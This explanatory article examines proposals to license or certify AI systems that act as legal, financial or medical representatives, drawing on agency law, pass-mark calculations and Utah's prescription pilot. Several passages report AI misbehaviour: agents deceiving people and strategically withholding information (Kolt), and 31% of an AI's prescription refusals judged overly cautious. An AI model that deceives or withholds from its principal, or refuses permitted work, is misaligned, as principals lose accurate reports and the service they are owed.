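# Certifying AI systems to act as legal or financial representatives of people

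## How people are licensed to represent others

An AI representative is an AI system that negotiates, contracts, files or argues on behalf of a person, called the principal. People already use AI systems to draft legal claims, compare savings products and buy goods. Humans who do comparable work for pay usually need official permission first. For example, a lawyer must join the bar, and a broker must pass examinations and register. People in law and AI governance disagree about whether software should also have to prove its competence.

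The proposals differ mostly in what a public authority would check. It could test the AI system and certify it for particular tasks. It could authorise the firm that supplies the system and hold that firm accountable, or reserve the work for licensed humans, who may use AI as a tool. Some writers would drop entry controls and let courts and regulators act when harm occurs. Others would verify only whom the software acts for and what it may do. Each proposal is partly based on the rules for human representatives.

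### What a representative does

Representatives do several kinds of work, with different risks for the principal. An adviser sets out options, and nothing changes until the principal acts on one of them. A negotiator may reveal the principal's lowest acceptable price or make a concession that is hard to take back. A representative with power to sign contracts can leave the principal owing money. An advocate before a court or tribunal may make admissions or miss deadlines, and the principal may have no way to undo the result.

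In common-law countries, the law of agency governs most relationships in which one person represents another. Lawyers call the representative an "agent". Computer scientists use the word more broadly, for software that pursues a goal with some independence, whether or not it acts for anybody. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US common law that judges often follow, agency arises when a principal shows assent to an agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so.

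Authority determines whether an agent's act counts as the principal's. An agent has actual authority when, at the moment of acting, it reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done, based on what the principal has said or done. Desai and Riedl (2026) give an example in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. At three in the afternoon, an employer tells an assistant that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, adds that it is urgent, and picks up the phone without mentioning a courier. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl conclude that the assistant probably had implied authority to choose the most expensive option because the task was urgent and the employer gave no further direction. If so, the employer must reimburse the cost.

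Apparent authority protects third parties who reasonably believe, because of something the principal said or did, that someone may act for the principal. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* illustrates it with a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she has authority to make agreements for new products. Under the Restatement, the distributor's belief has to rest on the owner's conduct, such as making her manager, and not on her word alone. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. An owner who dismisses the manager without telling suppliers may still have to pay for what she orders the following week.

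Third parties also need to know whom they are dealing with. When an agent with authority names the principal, the contract is between the principal and the third party. When the agent conceals the principal's identity or existence, the agent also becomes a party to the contract, because the third party had no chance to judge whether the principal could pay. Desai and Riedl explain the rule as an incentive for agents to share information, though it works only on an agent that has something to lose.

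The agent owes the principal a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in another person's interest. Under the Restatement, the duty of loyalty means that an agent may not take a benefit from a third party for doing the deal, act for the opposing side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. The principal can consent to any of these, but the agent must first disclose the material facts in good faith. The duty of care requires the "care, competence, and diligence normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances", and an agent with special skills must meet the standard for agents with those skills.

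A human agent's duty of loyalty applies even where the principal's instructions are incomplete. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, without specifying the platform, the customers or the type of marketing. A human agent given that instruction would have to make reasonable inferences about what the principal wanted, sometimes ask, and never exploit the ambiguity for private gain. Kolt finds limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. They can still fail the principal, for example by using confidential information to produce marketing or train new models, and the companies that build the most advanced agents are for-profit.

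A principal enforces most of these duties by suing after a breach, which requires the principal to recognise bad service. As Kolt points out, a candidate knows more about their own competence than the employer does before hiring; afterwards, the employer may still struggle to tell whether the work was good. Clients of lawyers and brokers are especially badly placed to judge, because they hire someone for knowledge they lack. Licensing has someone with that knowledge do part of the checking before the work begins.

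### Licence, certification, registration, authorisation

Licensing, certification, registration and authorisation have different meanings in law, although they overlap in ordinary speech. A licence is legal permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Certification is a finding by a named body that a person or system meets a stated standard, and the law may or may not require it. Registration puts a name on an official list, sometimes without any test of skill. Authorisation is a regulator's permission for a firm to carry on a regulated activity.

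Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, distinguished two ways the state can regulate a profession. It can reserve the title, so that only people who meet the profession's criteria may call themselves lawyers or physicians, or it can reserve the work, so that nobody else may do it under any name. Reserving only the title informs clients and leaves them free to hire someone cheaper who lacks it, while reserving the work removes that option. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* (Haupt, 2019) takes up Posner's view that the choice should depend on how much harm the professional can do.

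Official labels are a poor guide to which arrangement is in force. A US patent agent "registers" with the Patent and Trademark Office, but registration requires passing an examination, and people who aren't registered may not handle others' patent applications as a business, so the registration is in substance a licence. A firm that registers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as an investment adviser files disclosures and takes on legal duties, but the firm itself doesn't sit a test. A safer way to classify any scheme, including one for AI, is to ask what happens to someone who does the work without the credential.

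### The parts of a human licence

Haupt describes competence as the core purpose of professional licensing, and places licensing in a wider framework that includes fiduciary duties, malpractice liability, professional ethics and discipline. How much licensing improves service in practice is contested. A licensing regime has several parts. An entry examination tests a sample of a candidate's knowledge on one day. A character check looks for past dishonesty, which an examination is unlikely to reveal. During supervised practice, a senior person watches the newcomer handle real matters. Continuing education covers changes in law and markets after the exam. Insurance or a compensation fund pays clients when something goes wrong, and discipline, up to removal, deals with unfit practitioners who passed the earlier checks.

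The table compares five US roles. State rules vary, so the entries give the usual pattern. FINRA is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulatory body for brokerage firms. An enrolled agent is a tax practitioner who has permission to represent taxpayers before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and need not be a lawyer.

| Role | Entry exam | Character check | Supervised practice | Continuing education | Insurance or compensation fund | Discipline and removal |
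|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Bar exam, plus an ethics exam in most states; a few states offer other routes | Character and fitness review | None after law school in most states | Compulsory in most states | Client protection funds cover theft; few states make malpractice insurance compulsory | State courts suspend or disbar |
| Securities representative | Securities Industry Essentials exam plus one for the job, such as Series 7 | Fingerprints; disclosure of criminal and disciplinary history | Permanent, under a member firm | Annual | A national fund covers missing assets when a brokerage fails | FINRA fines, suspends or bars |
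| Investment adviser representative | Series 65, or Series 66 with Series 7; some credentials substitute | State review of a similar disclosure form | Under the advisory firm, which may be a one-person business | Compulsory in some states | Rarely compulsory | SEC or state regulator suspends or bars |
| Real estate salesperson | Course and state exam | Criminal history check in most states | Under a licensed broker | Compulsory in most states | Recovery fund in many states; insurance compulsory in some | State commission suspends or revokes |
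| Enrolled agent | Three-part tax exam, or qualifying past service at the IRS | Background and personal tax check | None | 72 hours every three years | Not compulsory | IRS censures, suspends or disbars |

Lawyers have the broadest permission in the table, and in most states they need no period of supervised work after graduating. Securities representatives must work for a firm and remain under supervision for as long as they do the job. The assurance behind a financial licence therefore comes partly from the individual and partly from the firm, which must supervise them and is held responsible if it fails to.

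Compensation funds cover only some of the losses clients suffer. Client protection funds repay people whose lawyers stole from them, and the brokerage fund replaces missing cash and securities, but neither pays for bad advice. A client who loses money through honest incompetence generally has to bring a claim against the professional, and may not recover the money if the professional lacks insurance or sufficient assets.

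The enrolled agent is arguably the nearest human precedent for giving AI limited permission to represent people. Someone without a law degree can pass a tax examination and then argue a taxpayer's case to the IRS. They may not conduct a divorce case, and they must pass a further examination to appear in the US Tax Court. Patent agents work within similar limits and must also show scientific or technical training. Florida once tried to stop a registered patent practitioner who was not a lawyer for practising law. The US Supreme Court ruled against the state in *Sperry v. Florida* (1963) because federal law permitted the work. US law has thus accepted non-lawyer representatives for decades where the task is narrow and a specific body tests candidates for it.

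Haupt thinks that control at the point of entry carries over to software in principle, because a machine doing a task unsupervised should need evidence of skill if a human would. Haupt also thinks that the system itself should be licensed in advance. Discipline carries over less well. The threat of sanctions may bring a human back to the professional standard, but it is unlikely to change how a machine-learning system behaves, and punishing the system's programmers makes less sense the more its behaviour comes from training rather than from their choices.

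Haupt also wrote in 2019 that licensing the supervising professional would be enough for the time being, because AI seldom gave advice on its own. Such unsupervised advice is no longer rare. Bonardi and Branting (2024) report in *Certifying Legal AI Assistants for Unrepresented Litigants* that people without lawyers already rely on chatbots in legal proceedings, sometimes to their detriment. In those cases, no professional reviews the system's advice before it reaches the user.

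### What counts as practising law

A person needs a licence only for work that the law reserves for licence holders. Unauthorised practice of law, for example, means doing work reserved for licensed lawyers without being one, and its scope varies by jurisdiction.

In the United States, the work reserved for lawyers is broad and its limits are unclear. Bonardi and Branting write that giving legal advice counts as practising law, and that many jurisdictions also include drafting legal documents. An American Bar Association task force tried to write a model definition of the practice of law, but concluded in 2003 that it could not and left the job to each state. In April 2024, a New York State Bar Association task force on AI had the same difficulty and fell back on the adage "You know it when you see it."

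Non-lawyers generally may not represent another person in litigation, but Bonardi and Branting list exceptions in many jurisdictions for small-claims courts, landlord-tenant tribunals and some administrative agencies, and for law students who represent poor clients as part of their training.

England and Wales start from the opposite end. Section 12 of the Legal Services Act 2007 lists the reserved activities:

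- appearing as an advocate in court (a "right of audience");
- conducting litigation;
- preparing certain documents, chiefly for transfers of land;
- probate work;
- notarial work;
- administering oaths.

Anyone may do work that is not on the list unless another statute restricts it, as one does for immigration advice. General legal advice is not on the list, so an unqualified person may sell it, though not under the title of solicitor. Bonardi and Branting attribute this position to the whole United Kingdom, but Scotland and Northern Ireland regulate legal services under their own rules.

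A tenant whose landlord refuses to return a deposit might ask a service run by non-lawyers whether the refusal is lawful, have it draft a letter, and then want it to issue a claim and speak at the hearing. In many US states, the service may be engaging in unauthorised practice at the first step if its answer applies the law to the tenant's own facts rather than giving general information. In England, answering the question and drafting the letter are unreserved activities. The statutory restrictions apply when the service takes over the conduct of the court case or asks to address the judge. An AI product that only answers such questions and drafts letters can therefore be lawful in London but possibly unauthorised practice in an American state, regardless of the quality of its answers.

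### No legal personality

Licensing also assumes that there is somebody to license. Under present law, nobody can sue or discipline an AI system, because it has no legal personality. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations, commonly the ability to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. Legal systems create personality and can grant different rights and obligations to different entities. Companies have fewer than humans, and temples in India and a river in New Zealand have some form of personality.

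The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on English law and new technology, started from the same premise in July 2026. Its statement, Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, covers unintended harms. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, an AI system cannot itself be liable, so the law must allocate responsibility among others, and existing principles can generally do this without a special regime for AI. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* similarly says that AI agents cannot pay damages or appear in court, and that American courts will probably use agency law, product liability, contract or statute to decide who is responsible for them.

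Whether software can be an "agent" in the legal sense is less settled. The Restatement's official commentary says it cannot: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Kolt (2026) calls this the apparent consensus but notes that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule as technology advances, and that the commentary cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholarship on the other side.

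Supporters of applying agency law to AI argue that it was made for intermediaries with discretion, including ones who depart from their instructions. Opponents reply that the relationship between a person and an AI system would no longer resemble one between principal and agent. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, adds that the doctrine stops helping where AI is most troublesome, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's authority, and responsibility for those acts would fall on the AI system, which cannot bear it. Desai and Riedl object that agency requires mutual assent, which software cannot give.

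One option would be to grant AI systems legal personality. The Law Commission calls the idea "perhaps radical" and sets out arguments for and against it. Personality might fill gaps in liability, encourage innovation by separating developers from some of the risk, and give AI systems a reason to develop safely, since they could be liable themselves. But developers might use the systems to avoid liability, and it would be complicated to give an AI enough money to make a claim against it worth bringing. The argument about incentives looks the weakest, because a judgment against a system matters only if it changes what the people in charge of it do. Desai and Riedl observe that software is not aware of penalties as a person is, and they warn against equating the negative scores used in training with pain.

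For the same reason, the last column of the table has no direct equivalent for AI. Disbarment has little effect on a model, so regulators and claimants have to pursue the developer, the firm that supplies the service, or the professional who relied on it.

Desai and Riedl do not think this is fatal, because engineering offers controls over software that no employer has over a human. Developers can require a program to report information to its user, with little room for it to disobey, and a purchase goes through only if the seller's systems accept it. Kolt is less confident, because AI agents can already deceive people and strategically withhold information, and it remains an open scientific question what such a system "knows" and whether it reports this accurately. If Kolt is right, a duty to report built into the software would need testing.

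### How much the human still decides

Much of the argument turns on how far the software acts alone. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, describes a five-step scale of autonomy, which credits earlier work by Feng and colleagues. Each step takes its name from the role left to the human. For someone with money in a savings account, it runs as follows:

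1. **Operator.** The saver asks a question, and the AI summarises the terms of an account.
2. **Collaborator.** The saver and the AI compare savings products together, and the saver refines the comparison.
3. **Consultant.** The AI leads. It builds a plan for switching accounts and asks the saver for preferences.
4. **Approver.** The AI prepares the application or transfer, and the saver signs it off.
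5. **Observer.** The AI carries out transfers within limits that the saver set in advance, and logs them for review.

"Consultant" refers to the human, whom the AI consults. Mills does not predict that every service will reach the observer step or that financial services will become fully autonomous.

The scale matches the kinds of representation in agency law fairly well. When the human is the operator, the main concern is accuracy. When the saver is a collaborator or consultant, Mills sees "advice-like influence" and a risk of over-reliance, which fall under the duty of care. Once the AI acts, the central problem is authority. An approver consents to each key step, while an observer relies on a mandate, the recorded instructions and limits within which a representative may act. A badly drawn mandate can keep producing unwanted transfers until somebody reads the log. Mills therefore places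 the deeper difficulties of consent, accountability and redress at the observer end.

An approval step can also be weaker than it looks. Mills warns that human oversight deteriorates when reviewers have too much to check, lack the right information or trust the output too readily. A saver who approves every transfer without reading it is in effect an observer who has set no limits.

A program's autonomy does not determine how much harm it can do, however. A program that moves small sums into savings on its own is highly autonomous but can do little damage. A program that only answers questions has little autonomy, but if it gets the deadline for bringing a lawsuit wrong, the user can lose the whole claim. Mills expects firms in retail finance to consider both autonomy and stakes, with more automation for tasks that are routine and easy to reverse, and stronger controls where an action involves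 a lot of money or materially affects the customer.

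## Certifying the AI system itself, task by task

The most direct way to license AI representatives is for a public body to test the software on each kind of work. A system that passed a test could do that work without a licensed human behind it. Bonardi and Branting have proposed such a scheme for law, including a way to calculate the pass mark. Medicine has gone further in practice. An AI system in Utah has processed prescription renewals since January 2026, at first with a doctor approving each one.

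### The case for testing software

Unauthorised-practice rules are meant to protect people from bad legal advice. Bonardi and Branting argue that this purpose gives no reason to block a source whose accuracy somebody has checked. Blocking it also does harm, because many of the people who would use it have no lawyer. According to *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025), a white paper from the National Center for State Courts, 66% of Americans faced a legal problem over a four-year period, and they resolved only 49% of those problems. In some courts, up to 95% of debt-collection cases end in default judgment, usually because the debtor never answered the claim. A chatbot that correctly explained how to answer could help many of these debtors even if it were worse than a lawyer.

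Software is also easier to test than people. An examiner can put thousands of cases to a program before anyone relies on it, and the result applies to every copy of that version. A lawyer passes the bar exam once and may practise for forty years, in fields the exam barely touched. A certificate for software could cover a task as narrow as drafting a tenant's answer to an eviction claim in one state, whereas testing human lawyers that finely would be very expensive.

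General-purpose chatbots already give legal advice without passing any official test. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) rewrote 65 American court cases about unauthorised legal practice as three-turn conversations and ran them on 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. By their count, 58.4% of the 26,910 responses contained advice that courts reserve for lawyers, and newer models gave such advice more often. Certification would at least let users know which systems somebody had examined.

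### From a list of tasks to an exemption

Bonardi and Branting would certify "capabilities". A capability is a computer system set up to perform one legal task, and a single assistant may contain several. The process would run as follows:

1. The certifying authority lists the legal tasks that people without lawyers need done.
2. For each task, the authority chooses a benchmark, a way of scoring it and a pass mark.
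3. The authority approves a query classifier, a program that reads each question and works out which task it calls for.
4. A developer applies for certification and shows that each capability on offer reaches the pass mark.
5. In use, the system answers only questions that need no legal capability or need a certified one. It tells the user when it isn't certified for a type of question.
6. The developer compares incoming questions with the benchmark. If the two have drifted apart, the developer alerts the authority, which considers whether the benchmark needs updating.

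Regulators of legal practice could change the law with one line, by adding "certified legal AI assistants for unrepresented litigants" to their list of exemptions from the unauthorised-practice rules. They could delegate the testing to an outside body that included technologists, academics and ethics specialists. In any state that adopted the exemption, the tenant with the withheld deposit could ask a certified system for advice.

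Bonardi and Branting prefer this to the traditional line between general legal information and legal advice, which they think is too vague to apply to software, since even a search engine that ranks one case above another is in a sense advising the user. They may overstate the difficulty. Escher and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each court case, and two annotators who applied the rubrics independently reached a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But developers would find it hard to plan for a line that needs a new rubric for each case.

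Finding suitable benchmarks is harder than the list of steps suggests. Bonardi and Branting pair each task with existing data to show that testing is feasible:

| Task | Benchmark they suggest | What the benchmark contains |
|---|---|---|
| Give general legal information | JEC-QA | Questions from China's national judicial examination |
| Draw out the person's goals and the relevant facts | LawBench "Consultation" | Requests for legal help that the system answers, mainly under Chinese law |
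| Identify a legal remedy | LegalBench "Learned Hands" | Laypeople's accounts of problems, to sort by legal topic |
| Assess whether the facts support a claim | SARA | Questions on applying US tax statutes |
| Predict the outcome | More than 30 datasets | Past decisions of various courts |
| Draft a court document | BUILDNyAI | Court judgments, with labels for the role of each passage |

Several of these test something other than the task. The "Consultation" data, for example, tests answering questions, but drawing out facts requires asking them. Escher and colleagues had four attorneys review ten transcripts each, and in every field the attorneys found that chatbots had failed to ask for necessary facts. Chatbots advised people injured in car accidents without asking about neurological symptoms, although clients tend to mention only broken bones. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure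 sale, chatbots suggested filing for bankruptcy without finding out whether the owner could afford to keep the house or would do better by selling it. Four reviewers are too few to estimate how common such failures are, but a benchmark made of self-contained questions would not detect them.

Differences in local law increase the number of benchmarks needed. Bonardi and Branting acknowledge that a benchmark for predicting the result of a protection-order case in one state may be unreliable in another. Covering six tasks in ten areas of law across fifty states would already require 3,000 benchmarks. Bonardi and Branting hope that researchers will build more once regulators promise an exemption to systems that pass. Until then, developers could propose the data they used to build a capability as a benchmark for it. That seems unwise, because a system can score well on data that was used to build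 it.

Getting an AI system to refuse questions outside its certified tasks looks feasible, since refusal is partly a design choice. In January 2026, Anthropic removed legal advice from the hazards listed in its guidelines for Claude. Escher and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, released that June, gave reserved advice 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5, though the models may differ in other ways. But refusals shifted with small changes in wording, and 21 of the 23 models gave more advice when users mentioned which state they lived in. Conversations can also move from a certified task to an uncertified one, so a classifier would have to consider the whole exchange as well as the latest question.

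### Deriving the pass mark

Bonardi and Branting set the pass mark by comparing expected benefit with expected harm. Let A be the mean value of correct advice, B the mean cost of wrong advice, and α (alpha) the system's accuracy, meaning the probability that its advice is correct. If U people use the system, the total benefit is U × A × α and the total harm is U × B × (1 − α). The number of users cancels out, so benefit exceeds harm when

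A × α > B × (1 − α).

Collecting the terms in α gives

α > B / (A + B).

Like a bar exam, the scheme would set a pass mark short of perfection. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system needs to be right more than half the time. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm, the pass mark rises to 67%, and if it does nine times as much, to 90%.

The authority then has to find A and B. Bonardi and Branting describe three assessment levels:

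- **Strict.** The authority calculates both values from evidence about what happens to people who receive correct and incorrect advice.
- **Moderate.** The authority estimates both values, considering best and worst cases.
- **Loose.** The developer voluntarily discloses the system's accuracy, and nobody weighs costs against benefits.

Bonardi and Branting concede that the loose level can't justify any particular pass mark, but think disclosure is still better for users than nothing. The strict level would be slow, because someone would have to follow cases to their end and work out what difference the advice made. They suggest estimating A from lawyers' market fees, but fees are a poor guide for a tenant who can't pay them and stands to lose a home.

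The formula also requires α to be a probability, and some of the proposed scores are not probabilities. For drafting, Bonardi and Branting suggest a minimum Bleu score of 85. Bleu measures how closely a text matches the wording of a reference document. One wrong date in a court document could lose the case even if the document scored very highly, so a score of 85 does not mean that 85% of the documents are usable.

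### When a high average hides costly errors

A subtler problem is which errors B should average over. As an example that is not from Bonardi and Branting, suppose a legal assistant receives 1,000 questions, and each correct answer is worth 1. Most questions are easy, such as which form to use, and an error causes the user a loss of 1. A few are hard, such as whether an unusual exception extends a deadline that is about to pass, and an error causes a loss of 50.

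| Type of question | Questions | Accuracy | Correct answers | Errors | Cost per error | Total benefit | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 950 | 0.98 | 931 | 19 | 1 | 931 | 19 |
| Hard | 50 | 0.40 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 1,500 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.951 | 951 | 49 | 31 on average | 951 | 1,519 |

An authority might estimate B before testing any system, by averaging the harm that an error on each question would do. Over all 1,000 questions, the average is (950 × 1 + 50 × 50) / 1,000, or 3.45. The pass mark is then 3.45 / 4.45, or 0.78, and the system passes easily with its accuracy of 0.951. But its errors do 1.52 units of harm per question, against a benefit of 0.95, so the authority would have certified a system that does more harm than good.

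The estimate is wrong because errors are concentrated where they cost most. Hard questions are 5% of the total but account for 30 of the 49 errors. B has to be the average cost of this system's errors, which is 1,519 / 49, or 31. The pass mark is then 31 / 32, or 0.97, and the system fails. Bonardi and Branting define B as the mean cost of receiving incorrect advice, which is consistent with this calculation, but they don't mention that its value depends on the system under test. The two ways of averaging agree only when accuracy is unrelated to the cost of an error. That is often a bad assumption in law, because unusual facts can make a case both harder to analyse and more expensive to get wrong.

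An authority therefore can't safely publish one pass mark for a broad task in advance. It could estimate the harm from each wrong answer on the benchmark and require the total benefit to exceed the total harm. It could also split the task, with a pass mark of 0.5 for the easy questions and 0.98 for the hard ones. The system would then earn a certificate for the easy questions and have to refuse the hard ones, producing a benefit of 931 and a harm of 19.

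This makes the query classifier critical. Each hard question it wrongly lets through loses 29.6 on average, about as much as the system gains from 31 easy ones. With these figures, the classifier could let through 30 of the 50 hard questions before the system did more harm than good. With a higher penalty per error, it could let through far fewer. Refusals may also do harm, since a person with an urgent deadline and no lawyer still needs an answer.

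### Licensing AI as a clinician

Proposals for medicine rely less on a single test score. US regulators have so far treated clinical AI as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks, according to *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025). A general model is harder to fit into that system because one company may build it, a second may adapt it and others may add plug-ins. The paper suggests licensing general models much as states license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

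A table in *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, matches the parts of a clinician's licence to an equivalent for AI. National tests of specific competences would replace board exams, and a supervised pilot at an approved centre would serve as a "residency". The licence would list the permitted functions, patients and degree of autonomy. Hospitals could set tighter limits and switch a system off if its results fell short. A digital licensing board would handle complaints and could put a system on probation, require changes, or suspend or revoke its licence. Supervising clinicians and their institutions would be liable for higher-risk functions, and liability would move to developers as a system became more autonomous.

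Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published a related proposal in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman described it in an interview with Penn LDI, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients in the clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases. It would receive a licence only after that, for defined work in that setting. For example, the licence might allow it to take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe. The licence would expire after one or two years unless renewed.

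The two proposals protect against different weaknesses of testing. An exam can cover rare conditions that a small clinic might not see for years. Supervised practice shows how the system handles real patients, who describe their symptoms badly or leave things out. Bergman also cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital program for predicting sepsis, as evidence that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results in a particular hospital. A median score alone would not prevent the problem in the worked example, because a system can beat most candidates overall and still fail on the questions where errors do the most harm.

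Proposals also differ on who should issue such licences. Bergman wants a federal office, funded by developers' fees, to issue certificates that bind the states, and advises states not to certify clinical competence themselves. Some policy groups prefer state licences. ALEC, a group that drafts model bills for state lawmakers, has a *Clinical AI Services Act* that would recognise autonomous AI as a new class of healthcare provider. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would license systems by role, informational or autonomous, and by the seriousness of the condition. Its findings state that regulation must not protect the economic interests of human incumbents.

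### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has tried a version of task-by-task certification that doesn't require the AI system to pass an exam first. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for a company that agrees to conditions, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, lets the company's AI system renew existing prescriptions for 12 months. The state's licensing division promises not to take enforcement action while Doctronic keeps to the terms. The agreement describes this as regulatory relief only, not an endorsement or approval, so it is closer to a conditional waiver than to a certificate of competence.

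The permission covers about 190 drugs, including blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants and blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances. The system may not start a new treatment or change a dose. It verifies the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the prescription label and checks a national prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. Complicated cases go to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one at any point.

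Supervision is supposed to decrease over three phases. A doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision after it is made. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. The protocol lists measures such as how often doctors agree with the system, but it sets no pass mark for moving from one phase to the next. As evidence of competence, Doctronic's proposal cited a study that tested diagnosis rather than prescription renewal. In that study, co-written by the company's founders, the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of 500 urgent-care cases.

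Doctronic must report to the state every month, and either side can end the agreement at any time. Patients keep their right to sue. However, the division agrees not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the AI handled, so doctors are less personally accountable than usual for these prescriptions.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctors judged 31% of the system's clinical refusals overly cautious. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent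 review.

Under the pass-mark formula, the choice between 91% and 97% changes how harmful a wrong renewal can be before renewals do more harm than good overall. If the first doctor's view is the standard (91%), the harm from a wrong renewal must be less than about 10 times the benefit of a correct one. If either doctor's approval is enough (97%), the limit is about 32 times. Counting unnecessary refusals in the same score would make it even harder to interpret, because they usually cause the patient a delay rather than an injury.

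The pilot was also too small to rule out rare but serious errors. Even if none occurred among the first 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If such an error did 100 times as much harm as a correct renewal does good, that rate would cancel out the benefit. Reviewing another 1,000 patients without finding a serious error would lower the upper limit to about 0.24%, which makes the second phase important. The agreement requires a review of every decision in that phase, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company plans to sample only 10% of cases.

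Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the programme in April 2026, complaining that it had heard of the partnership only after the system went live. The state declined and later set up a joint working group with the board. After about three months, the AI policy office reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. An outside security test had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit. In October, before the first agreement ended, Utah approved a system from Nolla Health that writes initial prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. That system also has three stages of physician review.

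### What carries over to law and finance

The closed list is the most useful feature for law. A legal equivalent of the drug list might cover particular court forms, in particular counties, for people whose answers to a few screening questions are all straightforward. Escher and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of chatbot advice, suggest clearing criminal records as a possible use for specialised tools, because the goal and the procedure are usually simple. Supervised deployment could also carry over. A lawyer could approve the first few hundred documents and later a sample, which would be more supervision than most states require for new lawyers.

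Other features of medicine have weaker equivalents in law. A doctor can judge a prescription renewal within minutes from the same facts the system had, and a pharmacist can still question it before the patient takes anything. The result of a lawsuit may take a year and depends partly on the opponent, so a reviewing lawyer has to judge a document without knowing how the case will end. Once it is filed, the next expert to read it may work for the other side and would benefit from exploiting a mistake.

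Recent legal proposals mostly require less than Bonardi and Branting do. The NCSC white paper proposes an exemption for companies that register each year, disclose that no attorney provides the service, protect users' data, offer a way to report errors and take "reasonable measures" to test accuracy. The draft doesn't specify a benchmark or pass mark. Companies could not disclaim liability, and the regulator could suspend or revoke their registration. An alternative version would exempt services certified by an independent organisation, which is closer to Bonardi and Branting's plan but lets that organisation set the standard.

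Colorado has taken a simpler approach. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence and the Practice of Law* describes a "non-prosecution policy" under which the state's regulator of attorneys gives low priority to unauthorised-practice actions against developers of certain legal tools. Such policies weaken the incentive to seek a certificate, because a company that doesn't expect enforcement gains little from an exemption. The draft exemption in the NCSC paper also leaves out general-purpose models not marketed as legal tools. Many people ask those models legal questions, so a certification scheme could test small specialist services while leaving the most popular chatbots untested.

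In finance, A and B are easier to estimate because the gains and losses are in money. Accuracy is harder to measure because returns depend partly on luck, so a test has to judge the advice on what was known at the time. Narrow, reversible work, such as moving cash between insured savings accounts, is again the best candidate. A fault that affects many users at once is a greater worry. The formula for average benefit doesn't depend on the number of users, but if a certified system gave the same wrong advice to 100,000 customers in a week, their combined claims could bankrupt the company that supplied the system. Mistakes by individual human advisers are less likely to happen at the same time.

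In *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, Bovell proposes licensing only AI agents that spend money, sign contracts or move assets. A body modelled on the Visa card network would link each agent to a verified person or company and could revoke the agent's licence for fraud. The licence would show who is responsible for the agent, but would not test whether the agent does its work well.

A certificate of accuracy doesn't give people the other protections that Escher and colleagues say a lawyer's client gets, which are confidentiality, a duty of loyalty and somebody to sue for malpractice. In one transcript, a chatbot asked a migrant about visa violations and arrests, although the answers would have had none of the legal protection that covers conversations with a lawyer. Because software can't owe such duties, an opinion piece on law, medicine and finance, summarised in CLEAR's *Licensing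 questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, opposes licensing the algorithm. The piece would make the organisations that develop and deploy AI responsible for accuracy testing, disclosure of limitations, human oversight, record-keeping and foreseeable harm. Testing would then be one of a firm's continuing duties, along with others that benchmarks don't measure.

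## Authorising the firm: AI law practices

A regulator can also authorise the firm that uses the software instead of testing the software itself. The firm must have named lawyers and insurance, and it owes duties to its clients, but it chooses its own tools. If the software makes a mistake, the client can complain about the firm or sue it, just as if a trainee had made it. Clients therefore get confidentiality, loyalty and a route to compensation, which a certificate of accuracy does not provide.

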